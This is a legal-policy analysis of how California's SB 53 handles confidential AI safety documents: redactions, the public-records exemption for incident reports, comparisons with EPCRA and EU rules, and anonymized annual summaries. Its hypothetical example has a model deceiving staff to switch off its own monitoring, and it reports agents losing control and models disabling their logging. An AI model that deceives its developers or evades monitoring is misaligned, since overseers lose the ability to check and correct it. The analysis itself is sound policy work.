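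In the virology example, a European official could read the 60 percent threshold, while the public might see only a short summary. The AI Office could ask the company why it had removed the number from the public version. But the AI Act itself doesn't require the framework to be public, so the Commission would have trouble punishing a company just for publishing too little of it.

The EU's rules on official records are more flexible than California's exemption. The AI Act obliges the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but the EU's general regulation on access to documents lets members of the public request documents that the Commission holds. The Commission can refuse in order to protect a company's commercial interests, but it must consider whether an overriding public interest favors disclosure, and the requester can challenge a refusal in court. A request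 for a complete safety framework would probably fail, especially if publication would endanger public security, but the requester would get a decision on that particular document.

Under the code, several of the largest developers have already agreed to give a government unredacted safety documents, so they can't easily claim that giving California the full text is unworkable. They may still trust the AI Office's security more than a state agency's, and each additional copy is another target for thieves.

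### A test for secrecy claims in chemical reporting

None of these AI rules gives the public a way to have a trade-secret claim tested, but the US Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA) does. Congress passed it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Companies covered by the law must report the hazardous chemicals they store and the toxic chemicals they release, and most of this information is public.

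A company can withhold only the specific identity of a chemical as a trade secret. It must still give a generic description, such as the chemical's class, along with the rest of the required information. A neighbor might learn how much of a toxic solvent a factory keeps, but not the solvent's exact name. The law doesn't let a company withhold the chemical's identity from the emergency notice it must give after a dangerous release.

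When it makes the claim, the company must send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the chemical's name and an explanation of why it is secret. It has to show that:

- it has kept the name confidential and taken reasonable steps to protect it;
- no other law requires it to disclose the name;
- disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position;
- competitors couldn't readily discover the name by reverse engineering, for example by analyzing the product.

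Anyone can then petition the EPA to disclose the name. The agency first checks whether the company's explanation would be sufficient if it were true. If so, the company gets 30 days to supply detailed evidence, and the EPA decides whether the claim is valid. If the explanation is insufficient, the company can appeal or, for good cause, add to it. The agency has nine months to decide, and either side can challenge the decision in federal court. The EPA can also start a review without a petition. A company that makes a frivolous claim is liable for a penalty, which Congress originally set at $25,000 per claim, before adjustments for inflation.

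The petitioner doesn't need to know the withheld information or prove that it isn't a trade secret. The company has to justify its claim to an agency that already has the information. Under SB 53, by contrast, the company writes its justification for readers who can't check it, and any official who doubts it must first obtain the unredacted text.

Under the test, a developer also couldn't withhold a model's score on a public benchmark if rivals could easily run the benchmark themselves. California's looser definition of a trade secret leaves that question open. To withhold the 60 percent threshold, the company would have to explain to the agency how a competitor could profit from knowing it.

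California can't simply copy EPCRA, however. The EPA rules on one narrow type of fact, with chemists to advise it, whereas a safety framework may contain test questions, security procedures and descriptions of unreleased models. Trade secrets are only one of SB 53's five grounds for redaction. A petition against a cybersecurity redaction would need a different test, because the issue would be whether a thief could use the information. If an agency took nine months to rule on a redaction, the developer might have replaced the model by then.

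A narrower version would avoid some of these problems. California could require developers to file the redacted passages and a fuller explanation with the state, and allow petitions only against trade-secret claims. Most developers would then have a reason to check their claims before publication, even if few people filed petitions. The state would need secure storage and technical staff, and Cal OES has not yet had to judge whether an AI company's methods are secret.

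The table leaves out New York, whose amended law largely follows California's.

| Law | Who holds the full text | Who decides what to withhold | Who can challenge it | What happens to a bad claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer | The developer | The Attorney General, through an investigation or lawsuit; employees can alert him | A penalty of up to $1 million for a large developer, if the redaction makes the document noncompliant; no express power to order publication |
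| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer; the Attorney General on request; the auditor as needed | The developer | The Attorney General | A possible court order; a civil penalty only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer and the AI Office | The developer, for the public summary | The AI Office can question it; the public can request the Commission's copy | No specific penalty for cutting too much from the summary |
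| EPCRA | The company and the EPA | The company at first, then the EPA if it reviews the claim | Anyone, by petition | The EPA can disclose the chemical's name, and a frivolous claim brings a penalty |

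## The exemption from the California Public Records Act

Under EPCRA, reports are public by default, and a company has to justify keeping any part of one secret. California's Public Records Act also makes nearly everything a state agency holds public by default, but the agency has to justify any secrecy. Section 22757.13(f) of SB 53 exempts critical safety incident reports, internal-use summaries and covered employees' reports from that Act.

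Cal OES, which receives the first two, already publishes reports of hazardous-material spills in a searchable online database, and its web guide, *Public Records Act Request*, directs people there. Anyone who wants to read about an AI incident has to file a request, which the office can refuse.

### How the Public Records Act works by default

The Public Records Act covers any writing about the public's business that a state or local agency prepares, owns, uses or keeps. This includes a document that a private company wrote if an agency holds it for its work. Without the exemption, an incident report would therefore be a public record once Cal OES received it. People requesting records don't have to give a reason.

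The agency can withhold a record by citing a specific exemption, such as the one for public employees' home addresses and telephone numbers, which the First Amendment Coalition's *CRPA Primer* (2023) mentions. If no specific exemption fits, the agency can rely on a balancing test known as the catch-all. It must then show that, on the facts of the particular case, the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosure, so the requester should win if the two are close.

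An exemption for part of a record doesn't justify withholding the rest. If a fire inspection report includes the inspector's home telephone number, the agency blacks out the number and releases the report.

Until the end of 2026, an agency has ten days to decide whether it holds records it must release and to give its reasons, according to LCW's *AB 370* (2025), a law firm summary. In unusual circumstances, it can take up to 14 more days. The California Legislature's *AB 370* lists those circumstances, which include consulting another agency with a substantial interest in the request and losing access to the agency's own servers in a cyberattack. These deadlines apply to the decision, not to the release of the records, for which the agency only has to estimate a date.

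A requester who is refused can sue. The agency must prove that an exemption applies, and the judge can read the disputed record in private before ruling. The agency pays the legal fees of a requester who wins, and a requester who loses owes the agency's fees only if the suit was clearly frivolous. These fee rules let people without much money sue.

### What section 22757.13(f) changes

Cal OES can refuse a request for any of the three kinds of report without showing that release would harm anyone. It doesn't have to weigh the public interest or separate the sensitive parts from the rest.

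The change matters most for an incident report's routine details. Under the default rules, Cal OES might be able to withhold the description of what happened, but it would struggle to justify withholding the date or whether the incident involved internal use. Under SB 53, it can withhold all three.

An agency must release what remains of a record after it removes the exempt material, but SB 53 exempts the whole report, so the agency has no duty to release even the harmless parts. The exemption also has no end date, so an incident report from 2026 could still be exempt in 2046. In *Williams v. Superior Court* (1993), the California Supreme Court held that a similar exemption for police investigation files did not lapse when the investigation ended.

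The public also learns less about what is withheld under the exemption than about what is redacted, because developers have to describe their redactions. The Public Records Act generally doesn't require an agency to list the records it withholds, so Cal OES could answer a request by writing that any such reports would be exempt, without revealing whether any exist.

The exemption applies only to government agencies. A developer or member of the public who files an incident report can publish it the next day.

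### Records at the edge of the exemption

To be exempt, an incident report must have been "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services" (Cal OES) under section 22757.13. That section requires Cal OES to set up a reporting mechanism for both developers and members of the public, so the exemption also covers reports the public makes through it. Amended reports are covered too, because the section allows developers to file them.

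A developer may make an urgent disclosure to the police instead of Cal OES. SB 53 doesn't exempt a disclosure that goes only to the police, because it has not been "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services". Records of the most dangerous incidents can therefore fall outside SB 53's exemption, though police records have their own exemption.

SB 53 doesn't exempt a letter in which a developer sets its own schedule for internal-use summaries, because the letter isn't a report of a risk assessment. The letter would probably contain little more than a date or an interval, and Cal OES would struggle to justify withholding the fact that a company reports once a year instead of every quarter. This letter is probably the easiest to obtain of all the records connected with the confidential reports.

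The summaries are clearly exempt. SB 53 calls them "summaries" in one place and a "report of assessments" in another, but the difference would not help a requester, because the summary is the only such document that developers must send.

**Cal OES's own analyses and emails** are also outside the exemption, because nobody submitted them to the office. If an analyst copies two paragraphs from an incident report into a memo, Cal OES can presumably withhold those paragraphs, but it needs another ground to withhold the rest. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said at an Assembly hearing that his staff had briefed developers on their duties under SB 53 and were writing operating procedures for AI incidents (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). The slides from those briefings would be sensible to request, since a general explanation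 of the law shouldn't reveal anything about a particular company.

SB 53 exempts only a "covered employee report", so the Attorney General would need a different exemption to withhold a report made by any other employee.

The largest gap in the exemption is for incidents below the reporting threshold. The exemption covers reports of a "critical safety incident", a term the law defines. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face fell below the threshold, but Snow told the hearing that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents and on sharing information. If either company sent Cal OES a written account of an incident below the threshold, SB 53, read literally, wouldn't exempt that account from disclosure.

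A court might hesitate to apply that reading to a company that filed a formal report out of caution. The company would lose confidentiality because the incident turned out less serious than it feared, and other companies might then report less. The better argument for secrecy is that the Legislature wanted to protect whatever is submitted through the reporting mechanism, whether or not the incident qualifies. That argument is much weaker for an informal email about an incident that everyone agrees was below the threshold.

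Cal OES promises more confidentiality than SB 53 clearly provides. On its portal page, it tells the public and developers that they can "confidentially submit" both incident reports and internal-use summaries, but the statute applies the word "confidentially" only to the summaries. An agency can't create an exemption by promising one, so the page wouldn't settle a dispute over a report that SB 53 doesn't cover.

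### Other grounds for refusing a request

Cal OES and the police could still withhold many of these records under exemptions that existed before SB 53.

| Exemption | Records it might cover | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints, investigations and intelligence information of certain agencies, including Cal OES, the Attorney General and the police | Urgent disclosures to police; Cal OES's threat analyses; reports from employees who aren't covered employees | Police must still release some basic facts about crimes and calls for help; an ordinary administrative email isn't intelligence |
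| Official information that a public employee acquires in confidence | A company's private account of an incident below the threshold | Unless a law forbids disclosure, the need for secrecy must outweigh the need for disclosure |
| Trade secrets | Technical passages in any of these records | The information must really be a trade secret, and the privilege can't be used to conceal fraud |
| Critical infrastructure information that someone gives Cal OES voluntarily | A warning that a model found a flaw in a power or water system | It doesn't cover information that Cal OES uses legal authority to obtain |
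| Preliminary drafts and memos that the agency doesn't ordinarily keep | Early versions of Cal OES's analyses | The public interest in secrecy must clearly outweigh the interest in disclosure |
| The catch-all | Anything else, including emails and the schedule letter | The same balancing test |

The exemption for investigations and intelligence is the most useful to Cal OES because it names the office and doesn't require balancing the public interests for and against disclosure. A threat analysis based on several companies' reports could well qualify as intelligence information. The exemption for information security would rarely help because it protects the computer systems of public agencies, not those of AI developers.

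For most records that SB 53 does not exempt, the practical difference is that Cal OES has to give a reason specific to the record for withholding it and may have to release part of it.

A newer law could close some of the gap for incidents below the threshold. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 979* (2025) requires Cal OES's cybersecurity center to write a "playbook" for sharing information about AI and cyber threats by 1 January 2027. Information about cyber threats and defenses that anyone shares under the playbook will be confidential "notwithstanding any other law". In August, Snow said the playbook was still in development. Once it is finished, a company could use it to tell the state about a breach like the one at Hugging Face, and the technical details would be better protected than those in a formal incident report under SB 53.

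### The constitutional condition

California's voters added the right of access to government records to the state constitution in 2004. Under Article I, section 3, any law passed since then that limits this right must include findings that demonstrate the need for secrecy. Courts must read all such limits narrowly, including older ones.

SB 53's findings, in section 6 of the bill, rest only on public safety and the response to incidents. They don't mention trade secrets.

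This omission limits how broadly Cal OES can apply the exemption. If it withheld a schedule letter because rivals might learn something from the timing, the findings would not support extending the exemption to everything a developer sends in connection with its summaries. Cal OES would have to rely on the separate trade-secret exemption and show that the schedule was a trade secret, which it almost certainly isn't.

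The narrow reading helped decide *Sierra Club v. Superior Court* (2013). Orange County refused to release a digital map of land parcels under the usual terms, citing a computer software exemption that included the term "computer mapping systems". The California Supreme Court found it unclear whether those words covered the map data as well as the software, so it resolved the doubt in favor of access and ruled against the county. A requester could make a similar argument about the schedule letter or an incident below the threshold.

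The narrow reading provides little help to someone who wants an ordinary incident report, because the exemption's wording clearly covers those reports. The exemption has no time limit, and a court is unlikely to add one, even though one of the Legislature's two reasons for it no longer applies once an incident is over and releasing the report can't compromise the response.

A requester could go further and ask a court to strike down the exemption because SB 53's findings don't "demonstrate" a need to hide harmless reports. The Legislature was more specific in AB 979, where it explained that attackers could use details of vulnerabilities in the state's computer systems. In SB 53, it stated only that the reports "may" contain dangerous information. The challenge would probably fail, though, because courts tend to defer to the Legislature on public safety and an official can't always tell which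 detail would help an attacker.

### Whether Cal OES may release a report anyway

SB 53 makes incident reports "exempt" from the California Public Records Act. California courts generally treat an exemption from the Act as permission to refuse a request, so an agency can still release an exempt record unless another law forbids it. Cal OES's guide to requests says the office "may refuse" to disclose exempt records. CalMatters used stronger wording than SB 53 when it reported that the contents of incident reports "cannot be provided to the public via records requests".

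SB 53's need-to-know rule effectively forbids Cal OES to publish internal-use summaries. A separate law protects employees who call the whistleblower hotline by requiring the Attorney General to keep their calls confidential during the initial review. SB 53 has no comparable rule for incident reports, so on its wording alone Cal OES could probably publish one.

A developer could argue that SB 53 implicitly bars public release of incident reports, because it lists the recipients to whom Cal OES may send them, all of them in government. This is plausible, but a court that reads limits on access narrowly would want more explicit statutory language.

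The other argument comes from AB 979, which Newsom signed four days after SB 53. Its rules for the playbook include a sentence saying that any Cal OES record that is exempt "under express provisions of the California Public Records Act" shall not be disclosed to the public. If that sentence applies to incident reports, Cal OES must refuse to release them. The words "any record" support this reading, which favors the developer. But SB 53's exemption is in the Business and Professions Code, not the Public Records Act, and the Legislature justified AB 979's secrecy by the need to protect the state's own computer systems. The narrower reading, which leaves Cal OES free to release an incident report, seems slightly better, though a cautious lawyer at Cal OES would probably still advise against releasing one.

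An agency that voluntarily gives an exempt record to one member of the public generally waives the exemption and has to give the record to others who ask. Giving an incident report to a journalist would therefore probably waive SB 53's exemption for that report. The waiver rule doesn't list SB 53's exemption, but the rule also covers "similar provisions of law". The California Supreme Court held in *Ardon v. City of Los Angeles* (2016) that an accidental release doesn't waive an exemption. Sharing a record with another government agency that agrees to keep it confidential doesn't waive the exemption either.

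Cal OES could unintentionally waive the exemption through a routine disclosure. In *Black Panther Party v. Kehoe* (1974), a state bureau showed complaints about debt collectors to the companies they concerned but refused to show them to the public. The Court of Appeal held that the bureau couldn't disclose them selectively. If a member of the public reports an AI incident and Cal OES sends the report to the developer for comment, a requester could argue that the same rule applies. Cal OES could reduce the risk by describing the allegation to the developer without sending the report.

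A company that learns of a planned release can sue to block it. The leading case is *Marken v. Santa Monica-Malibu Unified School District* (2012). A parent had asked for records of an investigation into a teacher accused of sexually harassing a student, the district decided to release them, and the teacher sued to stop it. The Court of Appeal ruled against him, but held that such a suit is possible even though the Public Records Act doesn't mention one. To win, the teacher had to show that a law forbade the release, because the court would not stop an agency from releasing a record that it was merely allowed to withhold.

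Under *Marken*, a developer could very likely block the release of its internal-use summary by citing the need-to-know rule. Blocking the release of an incident report would be harder because SB 53's exemption alone wouldn't be enough. The developer would have to persuade a judge that AB 979 forbids the release or that the report contains a trade secret.

The drug company Amgen tried the second approach after a journalist asked a state agency for the company's notice of planned price increases. In *Amgen v. Health Care Services* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against Amgen because it had already sent the notice to purchasers who were free to pass it on. An AI developer would be in a better position if it had kept its incident report confidential, but a "short and plain statement" of what happened may not contain a trade secret.

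The developer also has to find out about a planned release in time. The Public Records Act doesn't generally require an agency to warn a company before releasing its documents, although agencies often do.

### A request from filing to court

Suppose that in February 2027 the invented developer from the earlier example reports to Cal OES that one of its models deceived staff in order to switch off its own monitoring. A reporter hears a rumor about it. On Monday, 1 March, she asks Cal OES for:

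- any critical safety incident report the company has filed since January;
- any letter in which it set its own schedule for internal-use summaries;
- Cal OES's emails with the company about the incident;
- any record of the dates on which the company's reports arrived.

Two changes to the Public Records Act will apply by then. Under SB 1159, an AI system can't itself make a request, though a person can use one to help, according to Sheppard's *California Government Access Law Amendments* (2026). The reporter can have a chatbot draft her letter, and Cal OES may check that a human is making the request.

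AB 1821 would replace the ten-day deadline with ten business days, giving Cal OES until 15 March instead of 11 March. Jefferson Public Radio's *California lawmaker rolls back new public records barriers after fierce opposition* reported in summer 2026 that the bill would also allow an extension of up to 14 business days. Consulting the Attorney General could then delay the decision until early April. The bill's author dropped earlier provisions for hourly fees on commercial requests and for court findings of "malicious intent".

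On 15 March Cal OES refuses to release the incident report, citing section 22757.13(f). It has to give the refusal in writing and name the person responsible. It releases the schedule letter and two emails arranging a call, but withholds the other emails as intelligence information. It also says it keeps no list of arrival dates. Cal OES doesn't have to create one, but it may have to extract the dates from the portal's database if the requester pays for the work.

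She sues in Sacramento County, where Cal OES has its headquarters. Her petition would be much like *Verified Petition for Writ of Mandate*, which Loy and Field (2026) filed for a journalist against the City of San Diego. They asked for an order under the Public Records Act and the state constitution, a declaration of the journalist's rights, and attorney's fees.

The reporter's best argument for releasing the incident report is that the event wasn't a critical safety incident, so the exemption doesn't apply. To answer this directly, Cal OES would have to argue that the model's deception showed materially increased catastrophic risk. It could show the judge its evidence in private, but its position would be public, and the reporter would have confirmed the most important part of the rumor. Cal OES might avoid this by arguing that the exemption covers any report filed through the portal.

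The judge reads the report in private and finds that it describes a critical safety incident, so Cal OES can withhold all of it, even if releasing the second paragraph would be harmless. The emails take longer because the judge has to review them one at a time. If he finds that several contain only Cal OES's questions about filing deadlines and orders the office to release them, the reporter has won part of her case, and Cal OES will probably have to pay at least some of her legal fees.

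She may wait a long time for this. A 2023 lawsuit over records about an October 2022 death at Los Angeles International Airport was still before the court in February 2025 (Chalfant, 2025, *Tentative Ruling*).

The incident report might not be kept that long either. In January 2026, the California Supreme Court decided *City of Gilroy v. Superior Court*, a dispute over police footage of homeless encampment cleanups. LCW's *City Not Required To Preserve Records Withheld As Exempt From Disclosure* (2026) explains that, under the ruling, the Public Records Act doesn't require an agency to keep records it has withheld as exempt. Any duty to keep them must come from another law or the agency's own policy. SB 53 requires developers to keep redacted text for five years but doesn't set how long Cal OES must keep the reports, so the reporter should ask the office to preserve the file as soon as it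 refuses her request.

The same decision could help her if Cal OES had released the schedule letter only after she sued. According to Perkins Coie's *California Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of Declaratory Relief*, a requester who has received every record she is entitled to can still ask the court to declare that the agency broke the law, if the agency is reasonably likely to do it again. A reporter who covers AI companies would probably file similar requests every year.

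No request to Cal OES for SB 53 reports appears to have become public, nor does any lawsuit over one. It is also unclear whether the office had any reports to withhold. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any had come in through the portal. He talked about Cal OES's work with OpenAI and Anthropic but didn't mention receiving a report. Bauer-Kahan also said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. A request for only the dates reports arrived, not their contents, might answer her question.

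## How reports circulate in government, and the annual summary

The reporter in the last example can't make Cal OES release an incident report, but Cal OES may send the same report to other officials, some of whom are subject to different records laws. Each year the office must also summarize the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for covered employees' reports.

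### Filing a report and restricting access

Cal OES's reporting system was not ready when lawyers first advised clients on the Act. Today's General Counsel's *How GCs Can Get Ahead of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence* told companies to use the contact details on the office's website in the interim. By May 2026 Cal OES had opened a secure portal for both incident reports and internal-use summaries. Covered employees can use the Attorney General's hotline instead.

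Cal OES must review every incident report from developers and may review those from the public. The Act doesn't require it to review internal-use summaries. The office could comply by storing them securely without reading them, though that would defeat the point of collecting them. It must also decide how to sort incoming information about incidents, which Ziosi and her co-authors list among California's early design choices. One co-author, Michael Chen, now works at Cal OES.

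For internal-use summaries, Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to personnel with a specific need to know. The Act doesn't define that need, require a log of who has read a summary, or set a penalty for careless handling. It also doesn't specify whose personnel qualify, which matters because the Cybersecurity Integration Center, the part of Cal OES whose web page links to the portal, brings together several bodies. Its governing statute lists the Attorney General's office, the Highway Patrol and the FBI among them. Presumably, an FBI agent at the center would still need a reason connected with a particular summary to see it.

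The restriction on "any reports related to internal use of frontier models" could cover an incident report about a model that a company used only in-house, but it probably applies only to summaries, because it is in the subdivision on them. The broader reading would also be hard to reconcile with the power to send incident reports elsewhere.

### Sending reports to other officials

Under section 22757.13(e), Cal OES and the Attorney General may send incident reports and covered employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". They don't need the developer's consent and don't have to notify the developer. When they send a report, they must "strongly consider" any risks related to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security.

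An official can comply with that rule by carefully considering a trade secret and then sending the whole report anyway. A careful official would remove the sensitive paragraph or first get the recipient to promise confidentiality. Such a promise would also help Cal OES avoid waiving the public-records exemption, but the Act doesn't require one or forbid recipients to publish what they receive.

The list of risks doesn't mention the employee's identity. The Attorney General must protect it in his annual report, but the Act doesn't expressly require him to consider it before he sends a whistleblower's full report to a federal agency, for example. His reason for removing the name would have to come from other laws or from ordinary caution.

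In the list of recipients, "state agencies" most naturally means California's, so it probably doesn't include New York's new AI office, which will supervise many of the same companies from 2027. Foreign governments are not on the list either.

The sharing provision does not mention internal-use summaries. The omission looks deliberate, because the California Legislature named three kinds of document in the public-records exemption in the next subdivision but only two here. Combined with the need-to-know rule, the omission suggests that Cal OES is not permitted to forward a summary as it could an incident report.

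The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to transmit a "compliant document", which includes the summary. An absolute ban on sharing the summary, however, would make it hard for him to judge whether it complies. One of his lawyers investigating a suspected violation would have a specific need to know, and the Act doesn't limit "personnel" to Cal OES employees. Reading "personnel" to include that lawyer allows access for a particular investigation but not routine copies for other agencies. The Attorney General could also demand the summary from the developer.

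Legislators and federal officials have a weaker claim to the summaries. If a summary showed that an unreleased model could help an amateur make a weapon, Cal OES would have no clear authority under SB 53 to send the summary to the federal experts best able to check. Cal OES could tell them it was concerned, ask the developer to contact them, or rely on its general emergency powers if the danger were immediate. The Legislature could try to subpoena the summary. Otherwise, the state's most direct information about models used only inside the company may stay with a few people at Cal OES.

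### Which records law covers the copy

SB 53 exempts incident reports from the Public Records Act, which doesn't bind every recipient.

| Who has the copy | Records law | Effect of SB 53's exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Another California agency, or the Governor's office | Public Records Act | It applies |
| The California Legislature | Legislative Open Records Act | Disputed, but it probably protects the report |
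| A federal agency | Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) | None |
| Congress | None that gives the public a right to the copy | None |

The Public Records Act does not cover the Legislature, which has had its own, weaker statute since 1975. That statute, the Legislative Open Records Act, lets the public inspect legislative records, with exceptions for correspondence with individual members and for records that state or federal law exempts or bars from disclosure.

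A requester could argue that the second exception doesn't fit, because SB 53 exempts an incident report only from the Public Records Act, which never applied to the Legislature. The Legislature could reply that its own statute refers to exemptions in state law generally. The Legislature's argument is probably stronger. The constitutional rule that courts read limits on access narrowly helps the requester less than usual, because the constitution separately preserves existing protections for legislative records.

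The exception for correspondence is less secure. If Cal OES sent the report to a committee as background for a bill and staff put it in the official bill file, the exception would no longer apply, and the Legislature would have to win the argument about SB 53. A legislator could also discuss the report at a public hearing.

State exemptions don't apply to federal agencies, which follow FOIA's own. Developers would look first to exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and "commercial or financial information" that is privileged or confidential. The Supreme Court interpreted "confidential" in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual stores received from food stamps. Lower courts had generally required proof that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm, but the Court rejected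 that test. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It didn't decide whether the assurance is required.

A developer that had kept an incident private would easily meet the first condition, except for any facts it had described in a blog post. For the second, it could cite the promise of confidentiality on Cal OES's portal page. A requester would answer that California, not the federal agency, made that promise.

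The information must also be commercial. In a 2023 case about suppliers of lethal-injection drugs, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that information doesn't become commercial merely because its release might hurt a business. A description of how a product failed is probably commercial, since it concerns what the company sells. It is less clear whether the date of an incident, or the fact that the company reported one, is commercial.

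FOIA requires an agency to release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. Since 2016, agencies have also generally had to foresee harm from disclosure before withholding anything, although courts disagree about what that requirement means for exemption 4. A reporter might therefore get part of an incident report from a federal agency after California refused to release any of it to her. The federal agency could still cite exemptions for classified information or law-enforcement records.

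A requester would first need to know that the federal agency had a copy, and SB 53 doesn't require Cal OES to disclose when it sends one. The best clue might be Cal OES's cover letter, which SB 53's exemption doesn't cover. The developer might not know either. Under a 1987 executive order, federal agencies generally notify whoever submitted confidential business information before they release it, but if Cal OES forwarded the report, the submitter could be Cal OES instead of the developer.

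### Complying through a federal rule

A developer could also bypass Cal OES's incident reporting entirely. Cal OES may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document that it considers equivalent. The federal rule must:

- set standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter;
- be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

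The designated federal rule does not have to require any report to California. A developer opts in by declaring to Cal OES that it intends to follow the rule, and if it then breaks the rule, it also violates SB 53. A nonbinding federal guideline could therefore become enforceable in California against a company that chose to follow it. The arrangement ends if the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the designation, which Cal OES must do if the federal rule stops meeting the conditions.

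This route replaces only the duties in section 22757.13. The duty to send internal-use summaries is in the section before it, so a developer that reported its incidents to the federal government would still have to send Cal OES the summaries.

Cal OES's *End of Year Legislative Report 2025* (2025) reprints Newsom's signing message, in which he called the option of reporting under federal rules a "compliance pathway" and wrote that businesses should not face "duplicative or conflicting requirements". The Act could have served the reasonable aim of avoiding duplicate paperwork while still requiring that California receive a copy of each federal filing. Cal OES has no duty to designate any federal rules, so it could still protect its access by designating only those that provide California with a copy.

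Cal OES does not appear to have designated a rule so far, and there is no obvious candidate. The AI agreement that major companies signed at the White House is nonbinding, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). It could still qualify, since a guidance document can, but only if its incident-reporting standards were at least roughly as strict as California's. A 2022 federal law provides for reports of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but it wasn't written for catastrophic risk from AI and doesn't cover models that deceive their developers.

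### The two annual reports

Beginning January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since its last report. The Attorney General must produce a similar report about the reports covered employees make. Both annual reports go to the Legislature and the Governor.

Neither office's annual report had appeared by early December 2026, and neither was due. The Department of Technology must make its recommendations "on or before" 1 January 2027, but the annual reports are only required to begin on that date, so the two offices could argue that they have until later in the year to publish the first ones.

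Both reports must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, as well as anything another law prohibits them from including. The Attorney General must also protect the confidentiality of covered employees. These limits are firmer than the duty to "strongly consider" risks before sharing a full report. They resemble the grounds for redaction, except that a state office applies them.

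The Act doesn't specify what else the reports must contain. Cal OES could count incidents by type, describe their causes or do neither. The reports need to cover only reviewed incidents, so they may omit an account that a member of the public submitted but nobody at Cal OES examined. They will also omit incidents that a developer reported only under a federal rule. No annual report covers the internal-use summaries.

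An analysis of amendments to the July 2025 draft, written for the California State Assembly, describes a combined summary that the Attorney General would "publish". As enacted, SB 53 requires the two offices to "produce" and "transmit" their annual reports. The public should still be able to get these, because the law exempts the underlying reports from the Public Records Act but not the annual ones.

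### Four incidents and five companies

Anonymity is difficult because so few companies are involved. McKay, in *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind as labs the Act covers, and xAI would probably make five. Suppose there are only five large frontier developers, called A to E, that they file every report, and that Cal OES reviews four incidents in a year. It removes the names and prints these figures:

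| Type of incident | Internal use | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Deception of the developer | 1 | 2 |
| Loss of control causing injury | 0 | 1 |

If newspapers covered the injury, anyone can name the company behind the bottom row. The internal deception incident is harder to trace to a company. An outsider who considers the five companies equally likely gives each a 20 percent chance. Company A knows that it wasn't responsible, so it gives each of the other four 25 percent. If A can rule out B and C because they had no powerful model in internal use that year, D and E rise to 50 percent each. If A also remembers that D suddenly suspended internal use of its newest model in the spring, and thinks this makes D nine times as likely as E to have had the incident, it can be 90 percent sure that it was D.

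Cal OES could withhold small numbers, as statistical agencies often do. The federal agency that runs Medicare generally withholds counts from 1 to 10 in data about patients. SB 53 sets no such threshold, but if Cal OES adopted this one, it would have to remove the total of four and every number in the table except the zero. Legislators would learn only that there had been between 1 and 10 critical safety incidents, which is hardly enough to decide whether the law needs changing.

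A full table with four types of incident and two columns would have eight cells. Under that threshold, Cal OES could publish it only after a year with at least 11 incidents in each cell, or 88 in all. Most of those incidents would involve death, injury or catastrophic damage.

An annual summary covering 88 incidents might still not conceal a company that had most of them. In its November lawsuit, California alleged that OpenAI had admitted to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly, NPR reported. The public learned that figure because the state included it in the complaint and named the company. Many of those events may not be critical safety incidents, since loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. But if 80 of 88 reported incidents came from one company, a reader who guessed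 that any given incident was that company's would be right about 91 percent of the time.

Cal OES has better options than an empty table. It could print only the total, since "four incidents" doesn't reveal which of the five companies had them. It could also combine several years, although at four incidents a year the total wouldn't pass ten until the third report. Or it could describe a common cause without counts, for example that models had switched off their own logging, provided the description didn't help anyone repeat it. How much Cal OES must withhold depends on the meaning of "anonymized", which the Act doesn't define. Removing names is clearly not enough if everyone can still tell which company is meant, but Cal OES needn't suppress a useful figure just because a rival might make a good guess. Embarrassment to the company is not one of the listed exclusions.

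The first report might give the number as zero, since even OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). CalMatters reports that a state panel recommended wider reporting in November, which would produce larger numbers. A zero wouldn't identify anyone, so Cal OES would have no reason to withhold it, but readers couldn't tell whether no incidents had happened or none had been reported.

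The Attorney General has a stronger reason to be vague because he has to protect a person. Suppose his report mentions one complaint that a company concealed a test result. If only four covered employees knew about the result, the company could narrow the source to those four. To avoid this, he could report that he had reviewed one complaint and leave out its subject. A low count is also ambiguous here, since employees may have had nothing to report or been afraid to come forward. California's complaint against OpenAI accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

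## The case for and against confidential reporting, after the incidents of 2026

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts how California should govern frontier AI. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, and Wiener added the publication duties to SB 53 a month later. Several of the Act's opening findings repeat the report's conclusions almost word for word.

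The report mostly supports openness. One of its historical examples is the tobacco industry, which publicly denied the dangers of smoking while its own researchers documented them. According to the National Law Review, the report proposes that developers publicly disclose how they acquire training data, their safety practices, the results of pre-release tests, and their models' effects after release. But it also recommends a system for reporting harmful incidents to the government, and such systems often depend on confidentiality. Supporters of either SB 53's public documents or its confidential reports can therefore cite it.

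### Whether confidentiality makes reports franker

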